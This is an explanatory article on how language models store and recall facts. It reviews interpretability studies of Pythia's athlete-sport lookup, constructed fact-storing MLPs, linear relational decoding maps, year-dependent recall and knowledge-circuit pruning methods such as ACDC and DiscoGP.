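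Google DeepMind calls this hypothesis single-step detokenization, because in it each neuron maps the tokens of a name directly to facts about the person. If it were right, the five MLP layers would work in parallel, and one large layer could do the same job. The same neurons would also matter for every fact about an athlete, since detecting "Michael Jordan" is the same task whether the question is about his sport or his team.

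To check whether the layers work in parallel, the team mean-ablated the connection between each pair of MLP layers. The later layer received the earlier layer's average output, while the attention heads further up still received the real one. Performance dropped significantly, especially for connections from MLP 2. So later layers depend on earlier ones, but this dependence could be trivial. Suppose MLP 2 always doubles the surname's vector, and later neurons have adapted to the doubled version. Ablating the connection would then disrupt those neurons, even though MLP 2 had detected nothing about the full name.

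To check whether facts share neurons, researchers at Google DeepMind found nine facts about Jordan that Pythia recalls: his sport, league, team, college, shirt number, draft year and Olympic year, the film he starred in (*Space Jam*) and the team he owned. They mean-ablated every neuron in the five layers, one at a time, and recorded how much the log probability of each correct answer changed. For each pair of facts, they then measured how strongly these effects correlated across neurons. The correlation was very low for all pairs except the two years, 1984 and 1992, where it was moderate.

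Correlations this low are hard to reconcile with the idea that the same neurons supply all nine facts about Jordan. At most, each neuron that detects his name could supply a few of them. We shouldn't expect a perfect correlation even under single-step detokenization, because a neuron that Jordan shares with other basketball players would help with "basketball" more than with "23". The team also warns that self-repair could distort the effects of single neurons, and they studied only one athlete.

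### Non-linear excess

The remaining test was to find where the combination of the two names first makes a difference. For this, the team used a measure they call non-linear excess, which is how much more a neuron responds to a full name than its responses to the separate names would suggest. For Michael Jordan it is

E(Michael Jordan) − E(other first name + Jordan) − E(Michael + other surname) + E(neither)

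where E is the neuron's average activation. In the table, Keith stands for all other first names and Smith for all other surnames.

| Neuron | Michael Jordan | Keith Jordan | Michael Smith | Keith Smith | Non-linear excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND: needs both names | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 |
| OR: either name is enough | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 |
| Linear: 5, plus 3 for Michael, plus 2 for Jordan | 10 | 7 | 8 | 5 | 10 − 7 − 8 + 5 = 0 |

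The team used about 100 first names and 100 surnames, so the average for "neither" covers about 10,000 combinations.

A neuron can have a positive excess because an earlier layer already detected the name, so the team compared the excess before and after each neuron's activation function. For the four names in the table, the sum inside ReLU(michael + jordan − 1) is 1, 0, 0 and −1, so the excess is 1 − 0 − 0 − 1 = 0. After the ReLU, the excess is 1, so this neuron created all of it. If the sum had been 1, 0, 0 and 0, the excess would be 1 both before and after, and the neuron would only be passing on a combination that an earlier layer had detected.

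For each athlete, the team added up the excess that the neurons created themselves, weighting each neuron by its direct effect on L16H20, the attention head used to build the probe. They then divided this sum by the total excess in the probe's score. The median ratio was about 23%, whereas single-step detokenization would give a ratio close to 100%. Many of the neurons that write to L16H20 must therefore receive combinations that earlier layers have already detected.

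This result also helps with the doubled surname. If MLP 2 changed only the vectors of the separate names, the input to later neurons would still be a sum with zero excess, so any excess would have to arise in those neurons. The team warns against relying too heavily on the experiment, because it is complicated and involved several subjective choices, such as counting a negative excess before the activation function as zero. They say that the result was robust to these choices and that correcting for the shape of GELU didn't bring the ratio anywhere near 100%. Together with the other two results, this result makes the simple version of single-step detokenization very unlikely.

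### Hash and lookup

A sum of two name vectors is a poor starting point for a lookup. Let s be the weighted sum that a neuron takes of its input. Since each name contributes a fixed amount,

s(Michael Jordan) + s(Tim Duncan) = s(Michael Duncan) + s(Tim Jordan)

Suppose the neuron is active above a threshold of 1, and both players score 1.2. The scores of the two invented names must then also total 2.4, so at least one of them is 1.2 or more. A neuron that reads the sum directly therefore can't respond to both players without also responding to at least one invented name.

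According to the hash-and-lookup hypothesis, the early layers solve this by turning each name into a new vector that is nearly orthogonal to the vector for any other name. The vectors for Michael Jordan and Michael Smith would then be about as different as those for two people who share no name. The team calls this hashing, after the computer science functions that turn an input into a random-looking output. Later layers would then look up each athlete's sport. For example, a neuron whose input weights are the sum of all the basketball players' hashed vectors would respond to those players and to few other people.

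In the strong form of the hashing hypothesis, the early layers use no knowledge of athletes, so they should process known and unknown names alike, and a probe on them shouldn't recover the sport. Both predictions failed. The early layers' MLP outputs were smaller for invented names. Trained probes were already about 50% accurate on the sum of the name vectors, which is above chance, and their accuracy rose fairly smoothly from layer to layer. It jumped clearly between layers 4 and 5, which suggests some specialisation, but there was no clean switch from hashing to lookup.

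The evidence in favour comes from swapping surnames. The team averaged an MLP layer's outputs for two known names, such as Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, and did the same for the swapped names, Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. If the layer were linear, the two averages would be identical. The team divided the distance between them by the distance they got using unrelated unknown names in place of the swapped ones. A ratio of 0 means the layer preserves the linear structure completely, and a ratio of 1 means the swapped names are no closer to the originals than unrelated names are.

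For most of the five MLP layers, the ratio was between 60% and 70%. In the residual stream, which changes more slowly because each layer only adds to it, the ratio rose from about 30% after layer 2 to 50% after layer 6. MLPs are non-linear by design, so some of this would happen even without training, but the ratio was only 20% to 40% when the layers' weights were randomly shuffled. Training apparently made these layers better at separating names that share a part. The result was about the same when both original names were unknown, as we would expect from hashing.

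These results show that something like hashing happens, but not that the lookup depends on it. The team settled on a weaker hypothesis that the early layers mostly hash but also carry some information about the sport, which later layers strengthen. They think the evidence broadly supports this hypothesis but admit that the hypothesis is extremely hard to falsify. It doesn't specify how accurately a probe should be able to read the sport after each layer, so almost any smooth rise in accuracy would fit.

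### The baseball neuron

Neuron 6045 in layer 5 (L5N6045) was easier to describe. It tends to be more active for baseball players than for other athletes. Its ROC AUC is 0.893, meaning it is more active for a random baseball player than for a random other athlete 89.3% of the time. It raises the score of baseball and lowers that of football through attention head L16H20.

Mean-ablating this neuron raised the full model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284, which means the geometric mean probability of the right answer fell from 85% to 75%. Zero-ablating it raised the loss to 0.559, or a probability of 57%. This one neuron among 50,000 therefore has a noticeable effect, but Pythia can usually answer correctly without it, and the size of the effect depends heavily on the type of ablation.

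The neuron partly amplifies information that is already present. Its input weights overlap with its output weights (cosine similarity 0.456) and with the directions that L16H20 reads as baseball. When the team removed these directions from the input weights, the neuron's ROC AUC fell only from 88.7% to 83%. The neuron must therefore also use other information about the athlete, possibly a hashed name or an earlier representation of baseball in a different direction.

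To try to distinguish these possibilities, the team kept only the component of each athlete's vector that was orthogonal to the vectors of all the other athletes, about 1,500 vectors in a space of 2,560 dimensions. If this removed everything that baseball players have in common, any remaining response from the neuron would depend on something specific to the athlete. The ROC AUC was about 60%, clearly above the 50% expected by chance.

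The team later realised that the projection doesn't remove everything the athletes share. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every baseball player's vector is a common baseball direction of length 1 plus random noise of length 10. The average of 500 such vectors still contains noise of length 10/√500, or about 0.45. The other players' vectors therefore span only an approximation of the baseball direction, so part of that direction survives the projection and the neuron could respond to it. The experiment is consistent with both explanations, and the team published it as a cautionary example.

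"Baseball neuron" may not be the right name. In news articles, the neuron was active in baseball contexts and sometimes in those of other sports, such as cricket. On Wikipedia, it also responded to "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". A reader suggested that the response to "goal" fits a neuron that works against American football. This is consistent with the neuron's effect on the football score but doesn't explain its response to "External".

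### Memorisation and the lookup table

After these mixed results, the Google DeepMind team considered whether an explanation existed. In the fourth post, they define pure memorisation as a task where examples already seen don't help with new ones, beyond showing how common each answer is. For example, knowing that LeBron James plays for the Lakers doesn't help you guess Donovan Mitchell's team.

The argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of property. A macrofeature, such as an edge in a photograph, is shared by many examples and may help with new ones. A microfeature, such as being Michael Jordan, applies to one example or a few closely related ones. In a task that allows generalisation, a network can compute useful macrofeatures on the way to its answer, and researchers can look for them. Pure memorisation has no useful macrofeatures before the answer. Irrelevant ones, such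 as "the first name is George", may be present, but they don't explain the lookup. The intermediate values that produce the answer can therefore only be mixtures of microfeatures, with no simpler meaning.

To see what such mixtures look like, take three invented neurons that each add to the score of basketball minus baseball.

| | Michael Jordan | Tim Duncan | Babe Ruth | George Brett |
|---|---|---|---|---|
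| Neuron 1 | +3 | −1 | +1 | −3 |
| Neuron 2 | −1 | +2 | −2 | +1 |
| Neuron 3 | +1 | +2 | −3 | +1 |
| Sum | +3 | +3 | −4 | −1 |

Every neuron's output has the wrong sign for at least one athlete, but the sum of the outputs is positive for both basketball players and negative for both baseball players. We could describe neuron 1 as "3 × Michael Jordan − 1 × Tim Duncan + 1 × Babe Ruth − 3 × George Brett". This description is exact, but it only restates the neuron's outputs. On this view, training found numbers that add up correctly, and no neuron needs a role that we could describe more briefly than by listing its outputs.

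In this sense, the five layers are a lookup table, as is any neuron, layer or neural network on a finite set of inputs, even a network that recognises images by detecting edges. Because the description is always true, it doesn't distinguish Pythia from any other system with the same outputs.

The argument applies only to the extent that the task is memorisation, and cues in some names allow rules of thumb. Google DeepMind compares this to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorised. It also notes that a network can memorise correlated facts more efficiently together than separately. Jordan's league and team both imply his sport, so "plays in the NBA" could be a meaningful intermediate step. In the test on nine facts, ablating neurons had largely unrelated effects on "NBA" and "basketball", which gave no sign of such a step, but the test wasn't designed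 to look for one.

Even without meaningful intermediate values, the lookup could be organised in some describable way. For instance, the neurons might act as many weak, independent classifiers whose outputs add up. But whenever one such hypothesis fails, many similar ones remain, and the team knows no efficient way to search through them. The weights may also have structure. Goodfire's *understanding memorization via loss curvature* reports that changing weights in directions that store memorised content affects the loss on very few examples, while changing them in directions used for general computation affects it on many. This may help separate memorised facts from other computation, but it doesn't explain how a name leads to a sport.

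### The project in hindsight

Nanda and colleagues concluded that these layers probably contain little further interpretable structure, though they couldn't rule it out. They recommended treating the early MLPs as a black box that produces an embedding for a whole name, much as a model's embedding table does for a single token. Researchers could then study what this embedding represents and how later layers use it. Nanda later called the results fairly negative, and the results contributed to his shift from trying to reverse-engineer models completely to other methods, such as transcoders, which are sparser substitutes trained to imitate MLP layers.

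In the comments, LawrenceC agreed that there may be no good mechanistic account of memorised facts, and hoped that dangerous capabilities would depend on circuits that use the facts rather than on how the model stores them. He also noted that the fourth post contains no experiments to support the first post's claim that small networks trained to map pairs of integers to arbitrary labels were no easier to interpret, although the first post refers readers there for the details. The team told him privately that they had run several such experiments and left them out because the results were all negative. These networks would have been the clearest test of the argument about memorisation, because no rule of thumb can predict random labels, but readers can't check what the team tried.

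Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, proposed retraining the five layers to change one athlete's sport while altering the weights as little as possible, then checking which weights had changed. Nanda objected that the new weights might override the old fact without removing it, in which case they wouldn't show where it was stored.

### MLPs built to store facts

Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025) later worked in the opposite direction. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, they chose a way to store facts and calculated weights that carry it out. Their blog post *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* presents this as an alternative to the "forensic" study of trained models.

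Their simplest example looks up a number for each pair of tokens, like a first name and surname. Every token has its own coordinate, and the input for Michael Jordan is +1 at "Michael", −1 at "Jordan" and 0 elsewhere. The MLP is gated, so each neuron multiplies two numbers. For the "Michael" neuron, one is the ReLU of the "Michael" coordinate, so only this neuron is active. The other is a weighted sum of the input. To store the number h for Michael Jordan, we set the neuron's weight for "Jordan" to −h, and the output is 1 × (−h × −1) = h. For Michael Smith, the same neuron is active, but its weight for "Smith" determines the output.

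One layer can look up pairs exactly without a neuron that detects "Michael Jordan" and without hashing the names first. Ruling out single-step detokenization in Pythia therefore doesn't by itself favour hash and lookup.

For more general inputs, Dugan and colleagues choose the gate weights at random and solve linear equations for the other weights, so a single weight generally depends on many facts. To save parameters, the MLP first produces a short code for the answer, which a final matrix expands into a full vector. If there are F facts and V possible answers to each, there are V^F possible sets of facts. Specifying one takes F log V bits, so the number of parameters has to grow at least this fast. The construction achieves this growth rate when the answer vectors are well spread out, and earlier studies had found that trained language models achieve it too.

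But MLPs with the same growth rate can use different mechanisms. In experiments on random vectors, MLPs trained by gradient descent needed about 20 times fewer parameters than the constructed ones. The gap narrowed to about four times when Dugan and colleagues kept the two-part design but trained both parts. Trained MLPs must therefore store facts more efficiently, either through a better version of the same scheme or through a different one. A measure of how easily the answer vectors can be told apart predicted the required size of both kinds of MLP, with R² above 0.97. This suggests that the same difficulty affects both kinds, but it doesn't show that they use the same mechanism.

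*MLPs are Hebbians* (Garcia, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a second construction, which leaves the first two matrices of the MLP random and stores all the facts in the last one. The output is a sum of all the stored answers, each weighted by how similar its key is to the input. The random matrices approximately square this similarity. If two names share one of two tokens, their similarity might fall from 0.5 to 0.25, so the wrong answers interfere less. This is close to hash and lookup in a single layer. The construction also reaches the optimal growth rate, although its weights work quite differently from the short codes of the earlier design. We therefore can't infer which mechanism an MLP uses from its storage efficiency.

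Garcia and colleagues also prove that any MLP, trained or constructed, is equivalent to a memory of this kind, under a mild condition. Let φ(x) be the activations of the neurons for input x, and B the last matrix, so that the MLP's output is Bφ(x). Let C be the average of φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ over the stored examples xᵢ. If C is invertible, the memory's output for a new input z is

average of [Bφ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ] · C⁻¹φ(z) = B · C · C⁻¹φ(z) = Bφ(z)

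which is the output of the MLP itself. The equivalence is useful for proving how much an MLP can store. As an explanation of a trained MLP, however, it has the same weakness as the lookup table. The stored answers are the MLP's own outputs, and C cancels whatever the examples are, provided there are enough of them to make it invertible. The 1,500 athletes wouldn't be enough for one of Pythia's layers, which has about 10,000 neurons.

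Researchers could check their methods on constructed MLPs, whose mechanisms are known. They could measure non-linear excess in these MLPs or train probes on them, and see whether the results point to the right mechanism. This would help them interpret a median of 23%.

It is less clear how much the constructions tell us about storage in a full language model. Dugan and colleagues removed the residual connections from a one-layer transformer and fixed some of its attention matrices, so that information couldn't bypass the MLP and attention couldn't store the facts instead. The transformer then recalled more than 99% of the facts, even after they replaced its MLP with one that stored different answers. Pythia has no such restrictions. Garcia and colleagues also study only constructed MLPs in one-layer transformers and leave pretrained models to future work. Neither construction explains why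 Pythia spreads the lookup of an athlete's sport over five layers when a single layer can be enough.

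## Relations as linear maps: replacing the later layers with one formula

In the athlete study, Pythia needed several MLP layers to turn a name into a vector that contains the sport, but a linear probe was enough to read the sport from that vector. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, suggest that something similar holds for many kinds of fact. Once the model has represented the subject, they propose, the rest of its computation is close to a single formula:

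answer vector ≈ Ws + b

Here, s is the residual stream at the subject's last token after some chosen layer. The answer vector is the residual stream at the end of the prompt after the last layer, which the model converts into logits. The matrix W and the vector b depend on the relation, so "plays the sport of" has one pair, which should work for every athlete, and "the capital of" has another, which should work for every country.

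A function of this form is an affine map. W and b summarise every route by which s affects the output, through all the later heads and MLP layers, whereas the probe from head L16H20 used the weights of one head. Unlike a circuit, the map contains none of the model's components.

### Estimating the map

Let F(s) be the answer vector that the model really produces when the subject's vector is s and the rest of the prompt stays the same. F is not linear, but close to any one subject s₀ it is nearly so:

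F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀)

J is the Jacobian, a table of derivatives that gives how much each number in the output changes when each number in s changes slightly. Hernandez and colleagues calculate it for eight subjects and take averages:

W = average of Jᵢ

b = average of F(sᵢ) − Jᵢsᵢ

Each of the eight prompts also includes the other seven facts as solved examples. The researchers don't train W on labelled answers, but they do search for the best layer for each relation.

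W is too small. The derivatives at individual subjects underestimate how much the output changes from one subject to another, by an average factor of 2.5 for athletes' sports and 4.2 for capitals. Hernandez and colleagues link this to normalization, which rescales vectors inside the model. They correct for it by multiplying Ws by a constant β, which they set once per model. For GPT-J, β is 2.25, the value at which their two measures of success agreed best across relations.

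Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose an athlete's vector has two entries: x, which is positive for basketball players and negative for baseball players, and y, which encodes something irrelevant, such as nationality. The model computes

score of basketball = tanh(x)

score of baseball = 0.5 − tanh(x)

where tanh is an S-shaped function that is steep around zero and flattens out towards −1 and 1. The 0.5 is a slight lean towards baseball.

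We estimate the map from a basketball player at (1, 2) and a baseball player at (−1, 1). At both points the slope of tanh is 0.42, so W has the rows (0.42, 0) and (−0.42, 0). The contributions of x cancel in the average, which leaves b = (0, 0.5). Now take a new athlete at (0.5, 3):

| | Basketball | Baseball | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | 0.46 | 0.04 | basketball |
| Ws + b | 0.21 | 0.29 | baseball |
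| 2.25 · Ws + b | 0.47 | 0.03 | basketball |

The unscaled map fails because we measured the slope where the curve had already flattened, and the new athlete is on the steep part. The map therefore makes the athlete's contribution too small, so the constant, which favours baseball, outweighs it. Scaling the map by β makes that contribution large enough to outweigh the constant.

### Two measures

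Hernandez and colleagues define faithfulness as the share of new subjects for which the map's top token matches the model's. This is the narrower sense of the word, in which faithfulness means agreement of outputs.

Their second measure, "causality", uses the map in reverse. To make the model give another subject's answer, they take the difference between the two answer vectors, o′ − o, and calculate the change in s that should produce it:

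Δs = W†(o′ − o)

W† is a pseudo-inverse that inverts W only along its strongest directions, because inverting the weak ones would mostly amplify noise. The edit adds Δs to the subject's vector, and the model's real later layers then run as usual. The edit counts as a success if the other subject's answer becomes the model's top prediction.

In the example, suppose we want to turn the new athlete into a baseball player, using the second reference athlete's answer. The difference o′ − o is (−1.22, 1.22), and Δs is (−2.9, 0). The edit doesn't change y because W's output doesn't depend on y. The model now receives x = −2.4 and scores baseball at 1.48 and basketball at −0.98, so the edit succeeds. But it overshoots, since the real baseball player has x = −1. So a map can pass this test even if its slope is far too small, as long as it points in the right direction.

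### Results and failures

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts, including general knowledge, grammar and stereotypes. The team tested GPT-J (2021), GPT-2 XL (2019) and LLaMA-13B (2023), each only on facts it recalled correctly. In GPT-J, average faithfulness across relations was 59%, compared with 43% without β, and almost half of the relations exceeded 60%. Edits succeeded 81% of the time on average.

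Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, repeated the faithfulness measurement on a newer model, OLMo-3-7B, for 28 of the relations:

| Relation | GPT-J, faithfulness | GPT-J, causality | OLMo-3-7B, faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country's largest city | 92% | 99% | 92% |
| Country's capital | 88% | 99% | 88% |
| Athlete's sport | 76% | 94% | 95% |
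| Country's currency | 58% | 98% | 40% |
| Landmark's country | 36% | 68% | 80% |
| Company's headquarters | 21% | 49% | 54% |
| Person's mother | 14% | 39% | 7% |
| Person's father | 7% | 28% | 7% |
| Company's CEO | 6% | 31% | 5% |

The OLMo figures may look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers chose the layer and β separately for each relation using the same subjects on which they computed the scores.

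The map does worst on relations whose answers are people's names. GPT-J names dozens of CEOs correctly, but the map almost never gives the same name. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that there may be too many possible answers for the model to encode linearly at a single layer, and that it uses a more complicated procedure over several layers. The failures also occur in a model released four years after GPT-J, so they are not unique to GPT-J.

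Some high scores are less impressive than they look. The dataset has only five sports, so a map can often be right without distinguishing athletes well. Both studies also compare only the first token of the answer. OLMo's first token was "University" for 54 of 91 people in the university relation, and a map that always outputs "University" would match all 54. For presidents' birth and election years, Rohweder and colleagues at first got 100% because the model and the map both produced a space. After they corrected the prompt, the scores were 74% and 79%.

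They also built a harder test from 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city and for which OLMo names both cities correctly. The map for capitals got 12 right. Its errors included Paris for Ivory Coast and Morocco, and Geneva for Switzerland. It did better on the nine countries from the original dataset than on the 13 added ones, which appear less often in text.

Causality was higher than faithfulness for almost every relation, and for currencies the gap was 40 percentage points. Hernandez and colleagues take this to mean that a map can support a successful edit even when it doesn't fully capture the computation. The overshoot in the example probably explains part of the gap. The rest arises because the real later layers, not the map, turn the edited vector into an answer. A successful edit is good evidence that the model uses the direction in s that the map identifies, but much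 weaker evidence that the model then does anything like multiplying by W.

### What is specific to the relation

Rohweder and colleagues tested whether each relation has its own map by swapping matrices between relations. For the 22 countries, they kept the constant b from the capital relation but calculated the subject's contribution, βWs, with the matrix from the largest-city relation. This hybrid still gave the correct capital for 12 countries. The reverse hybrid gave the correct largest city for 8, compared with 12 for the original map. The constant alone gave no correct answers. For 24 athletes, hybrids between "plays the sport" and "plays the position" also did about as well as the originals.

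So the constant contains most of what makes these maps specific to a relation. The matrix seems to bring out what the model associates with a country, and the constant makes capitals in general more likely, which favours Canberra over Sydney. This is a small experiment on two pairs of related questions, and the researchers chose β after looking at an earlier version that used many of the same subjects. But Christ, Csiszárik and colleagues (2025) also found this pattern in *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models*, when they applied maps for one relation to the subjects of others, mainly in GPT-J. Some maps still gave the right answer more than 70% of the time. The map for a word's first letter worked for superlatives, many of which start with the same token as the adjective. The paper concludes that the maps extract coarse properties, such as a country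 connected with the subject, rather than distinct relations.

Christ and colleagues also compressed the 47 matrices, about 788 million numbers, to fewer than a million without losing accuracy. However, they trained and scored their maps against the correct answers rather than GPT-J's answers, so their results show what someone can read from the subject's vector, which may differ from what GPT-J does with it. The compressed maps were also much weaker on new subjects. On a larger set of 79 relations, they averaged 42%, compared with 30% for always guessing the most common answer.

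Rohweder and colleagues predicted which maps would be faithful without using the relation. They estimated a map from prompts such as "France is known for" and recorded how highly it ranked the model's answers to the 28 specific questions. This ranking correlated with faithfulness at 0.74 in OLMo and at 0.43 to 0.69 in six other models. They infer that a relation looks linear when the subject's vector already strongly evokes the answer. This is less likely when the answer is a person's mother, because people are rarely known for their mothers. They acknowledge that the evidence is only correlational, and their prediction overestimated faithfulness for mothers, fathers and CEOs.

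### One map, several mechanisms

Suppose a map agreed with the model on every subject. We still couldn't work out the steps in between. Say that two heads read the subject's vector and add W₁s and W₂s to the end of the prompt, while other components add r whatever the subject is. The answer vector is then

W₁s + W₂s + r = (W₁ + W₂)s + r

The Jacobian method would return W = W₁ + W₂ and b = r, which is exactly right. But a model with a single head that adds (W₁ + W₂)s would have the same map, as would a model in which the second head counteracts the first.

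This is close to what Chughtai and colleagues found in Pythia 2.8B, where subject heads, relation heads, mixed heads and MLP layers all contribute to the answer. They multiplied the matrices of individual subject heads by the final matrix and showed that each head acts as a small linear map. Head L22H17, for instance, extracts basketball but no other sport. Relation heads behave more like part of the constant term. When they replaced the outputs of the most important relation heads with outputs from other prompts, average performance didn't drop. The MLP layers at the end of the prompt also raised the scores of many sports by amounts that barely depended on the athlete. An affine map could reproduce the total without showing these separate parts.

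Chughtai and colleagues illustrate the difference with a model that decides whether a number is divisible by 6. It could memorise the multiples of 6. Or one component could add 1 for even numbers, another could add 1 for multiples of 3, and a constant could subtract 1.5. Then 6 scores 0.5, 4 and 9 score −0.5, and 7 scores −1.5. Only multiples of 6 get a positive score, so this method always gives the same answer as memorising.

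Researchers disagree about the steps that the map skips. In the three-stage account, the model assembles the attributes at the subject, and attention heads read out the one it needs. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models*, describe a different process in GPT-2 small. Two heads carry the country's name to the end of the prompt, where a later MLP layer adds a component that points towards the capital, as if applying a function to "France". The accounts overlap because one of these heads also converts some countries into their capitals by itself. Lv and colleagues report similar mechanisms in models up to Llama 2 7B.

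A map from "France" to "Paris" fits both accounts, because they start from the same vector and end with the same answer. The choice of layer makes the accounts even harder to tell apart. For capitals in GPT-J, Hernandez and colleagues took s after layer 3 of 28, so their map replaces most of the processing at the subject's position and all of it at the end of the prompt.

### Relation first, entity later

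The linear map also doesn't show at which layer each step of the computation happens. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) studied this in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, using activation patching at the last position, one layer at a time. The prompts covered capitals, languages, plurals and chemical symbols, among other topics.

If the recipient prompt asks for the capital of France and the donor prompt asks for the language of France, the answer "French" shows that the vector copied from the donor determines the relation. If the donor instead asks for the capital of Japan, the answer "Tokyo" shows that the vector determines the entity. With a 40% success rate as the threshold for taking effect, the relation took effect from layer 6 in Llama 3.2 3B and the entity only from layer 18. Across the four models, the gap between the two was 10 to 16 layers. With a 50% threshold,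 the gap shrank to between 4 and 10 layers, but the relation still took effect first.

In the middle layers, the relation could be transferred without its entity. When the donor prompt was about the language of Japan and the recipient prompt was about the capital of France, the models usually answered "French". The models still had the information about the entity at that stage. Copying the vector at the entity's own token changed the answer in 90% to 100% of cases in early layers, but in only 2% to 4% in late layers, after the model had moved the information to the end.

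This finding is compatible with having one map per relation. The last position already represents "capital of" when information about the entity reaches it, and W and b could describe how a position in that state responds to different countries. But the formula would look the same if the entity information had arrived first, so it isn't evidence about which came first.

Agarwal's result may also explain why, in the original study, GPT-J's map for athletes' sports works when s comes from layers 7 to 17 but its faithfulness collapses in later layers. Hernandez and colleagues suggest that later layers erase facts about the subject to make room for predicting the next word. A simpler possibility is that the heads have already read the subject by then. Changing s would no longer affect the output, so the derivatives would shrink towards zero and the map would give every athlete nearly the same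 answer. This would also fit their observation that faithfulness doesn't fall in later layers if the sport comes directly after the name in the prompt. In that case, the name's last token is at the last position, so no information has to move between positions. However, Agarwal didn't study GPT-J, so this remains a guess.

### Facts that depend on a year

The formula treats everything in the prompt except the subject as fixed. Hernandez and colleagues found cases where this matters. They stated a falsehood twice in a prompt, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and then asked GPT-J for the fact again. GPT-J gave the true answer only 2% of the time, but the map ranked it first 54% of the time. They present this as a way to reveal knowledge that the model doesn't express, but it also means that the map and the model disagreed on at least half of these prompts.

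Some facts depend on context even when the prompt isn't meant to mislead the model. "Cristiano Ronaldo played for" has different answers for 2010 and 2020. In *Tracing How Language Models Integrate Temporal Anchors into Factual Recall*, Niwa, Kaneko and Inui (2026) examined prompts such as "In 2010, Cristiano Ronaldo played for" in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and found that the year influences the answer by two routes.

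On the first route, the year changes the subject's vector. Copying this vector from a prompt about one year into a prompt about another made the first year's answer more likely and the second year's answer less likely. The probabilities of other years' answers hardly changed. A "2020" component shared by all subjects accounted for at most a quarter of this effect. A fixed map could work for this route, because it would receive a different s for each year.

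On the second route, information about the year goes directly to the last position, where MLP layers use it to make one answer more likely. Niwa and colleagues copied only this signal from a prompt with one year into a prompt with another, which recovered 37% to 49% of the difference between the two prompts. When they froze the MLP outputs at the last position, copying the signal recovered almost nothing. This information never passes through s, so the output of a map with a fixed W and b can't depend on it.

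Adding a vector v for each year, giving Ws + b + v(year), would not fix this for every player. If one player moves from Real Madrid to Juventus between 2010 and 2020 and another moves the opposite way, v(2020) changes Juventus's score relative to Real Madrid's by the same amount for both players, so it helps with one and hurts with the other. To get both right through the second route, the matrix would have to change with the year.

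In the study, the separate effects of the two routes added up to within 5% of their joint effect in three models and within 7% in the fourth. This shows that the two routes' effects are roughly additive for a given fact, but each route may still combine the year with the subject in a non-linear way.

A separate map for each relation and year might still work, but it would be a much less compact description than Hernandez and colleagues intended. How badly a single map fails should depend on the relation. For political offices, 64% to 75% of the year's effect came through the subject's vector, compared with 20% to 46% for sports teams. A map estimated from prompts about 2010 should therefore work better on prompts about 2020 for offices than for teams. Niwa and colleagues didn't fit any linear maps, so this prediction is untested.

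## Knowledge circuits: pruning a model to the connections a fact needs

A linear map can match a model's answers without containing any of the model's components. Another approach keeps the components and deletes the connections between them that a fact doesn't need. In *Knowledge Circuits in Pretrained Transformers*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) call what remains a knowledge circuit. For some kinds of fact in GPT-2 medium, a few hundred connections were enough to keep the right answer among the top ten predictions.

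### The model as a graph

Because components write to a shared residual stream, each one receives a sum:

input = token embeddings + outputs of earlier attention heads + outputs of earlier MLP layers

Each term in this sum is an edge in a graph, connecting one component (a node) to another. To cut an edge, researchers replace one term in one component's input. All the other components still receive the original value, so cutting an edge is more precise than ablating a whole head.

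GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 heads and one MLP. A head in the third layer has 27 incoming edges, one from the embeddings and 13 from each of the two layers below. The whole model has 11,611 edges, counting those into every head, every MLP and the output. Many studies count a head's incoming edges separately for its queries and keys, which determine where it attends, and its values, which it copies. This raises the total to 32,491. GPT-2 medium, with 24 layers of 16 heads, has 80,965 edges even without this separation. Nobody can test every combination of edges, so researchers need a search method.

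### Searching for a circuit

ACDC, an automated method from 2023, goes through the edges one at a time, starting near the output. It cuts an edge and runs the model again. If the result changes by less than a threshold, the edge stays cut. Otherwise, ACDC restores it and moves on. Yao and colleagues used this method and scored each edge by

score = log p(answer with the edge) − log p(answer without it)

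They tried thresholds of 0.02, 0.01 and 0.005 for different kinds of knowledge.

The search procedure affects which edges end up in the circuit. If either of two edges is enough, ACDC removes the one it tests first. It then keeps the other, which is now necessary although it wasn't in the full model. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, changed only the order in which ACDC visited heads within a layer and got substantially different circuits. Small losses can also add up if ACDC compares each cut with the graph left by the previous cuts. A thousand cuts that each lower the log probability by 0.005 would divide the answer's probability by about 150. Cutting an edge that suppresses the right answer gives a negative score, so this search removes those edges too.

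ACDC has to run the model for every edge, and Yao and colleagues needed one to two days for each kind of knowledge in GPT-2 medium. Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. It runs the model on two prompts, such as the Jordan and Ruth prompts, and then works backwards from the output once to calculate gradients. The estimated effect of replacing component u's output in the input of component v is

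(u on the Ruth prompt − u on the Jordan prompt) · (gradient of the metric with respect to v's input)

Researchers keep the k edges with the largest estimates. The estimate assumes that the metric changes linearly, which can be badly wrong. Suppose the metric is tanh(x), and the replacement changes x from 2 to −2. The metric falls by 1.93, but its slope at 2 is only 0.07, so the estimated fall is 0.28. Chen and colleagues also found that the method selected different edges when they changed only the names in a prompt, and that the overlap between the selections shrank as they kept more edges.

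Edge Pruning and DiscoGP search for all the edges together by training a mask that switches each edge on or off. Gradient descent can't adjust a switch with only two positions, so DiscoGP gives every edge a trainable number l. At each training step, it keeps the edge with probability

σ(l) = 1 / (1 + e^(−l))

An edge with l = 2 stays on 88% of the time, and one with l = −2 only 12%. Training lowers a weighted sum of three penalties: one for wrong answers from the circuit, one for the expected share of edges the circuit keeps, and one for right answers from the rest of the model. DiscoGP can also mask individual weights the same way.

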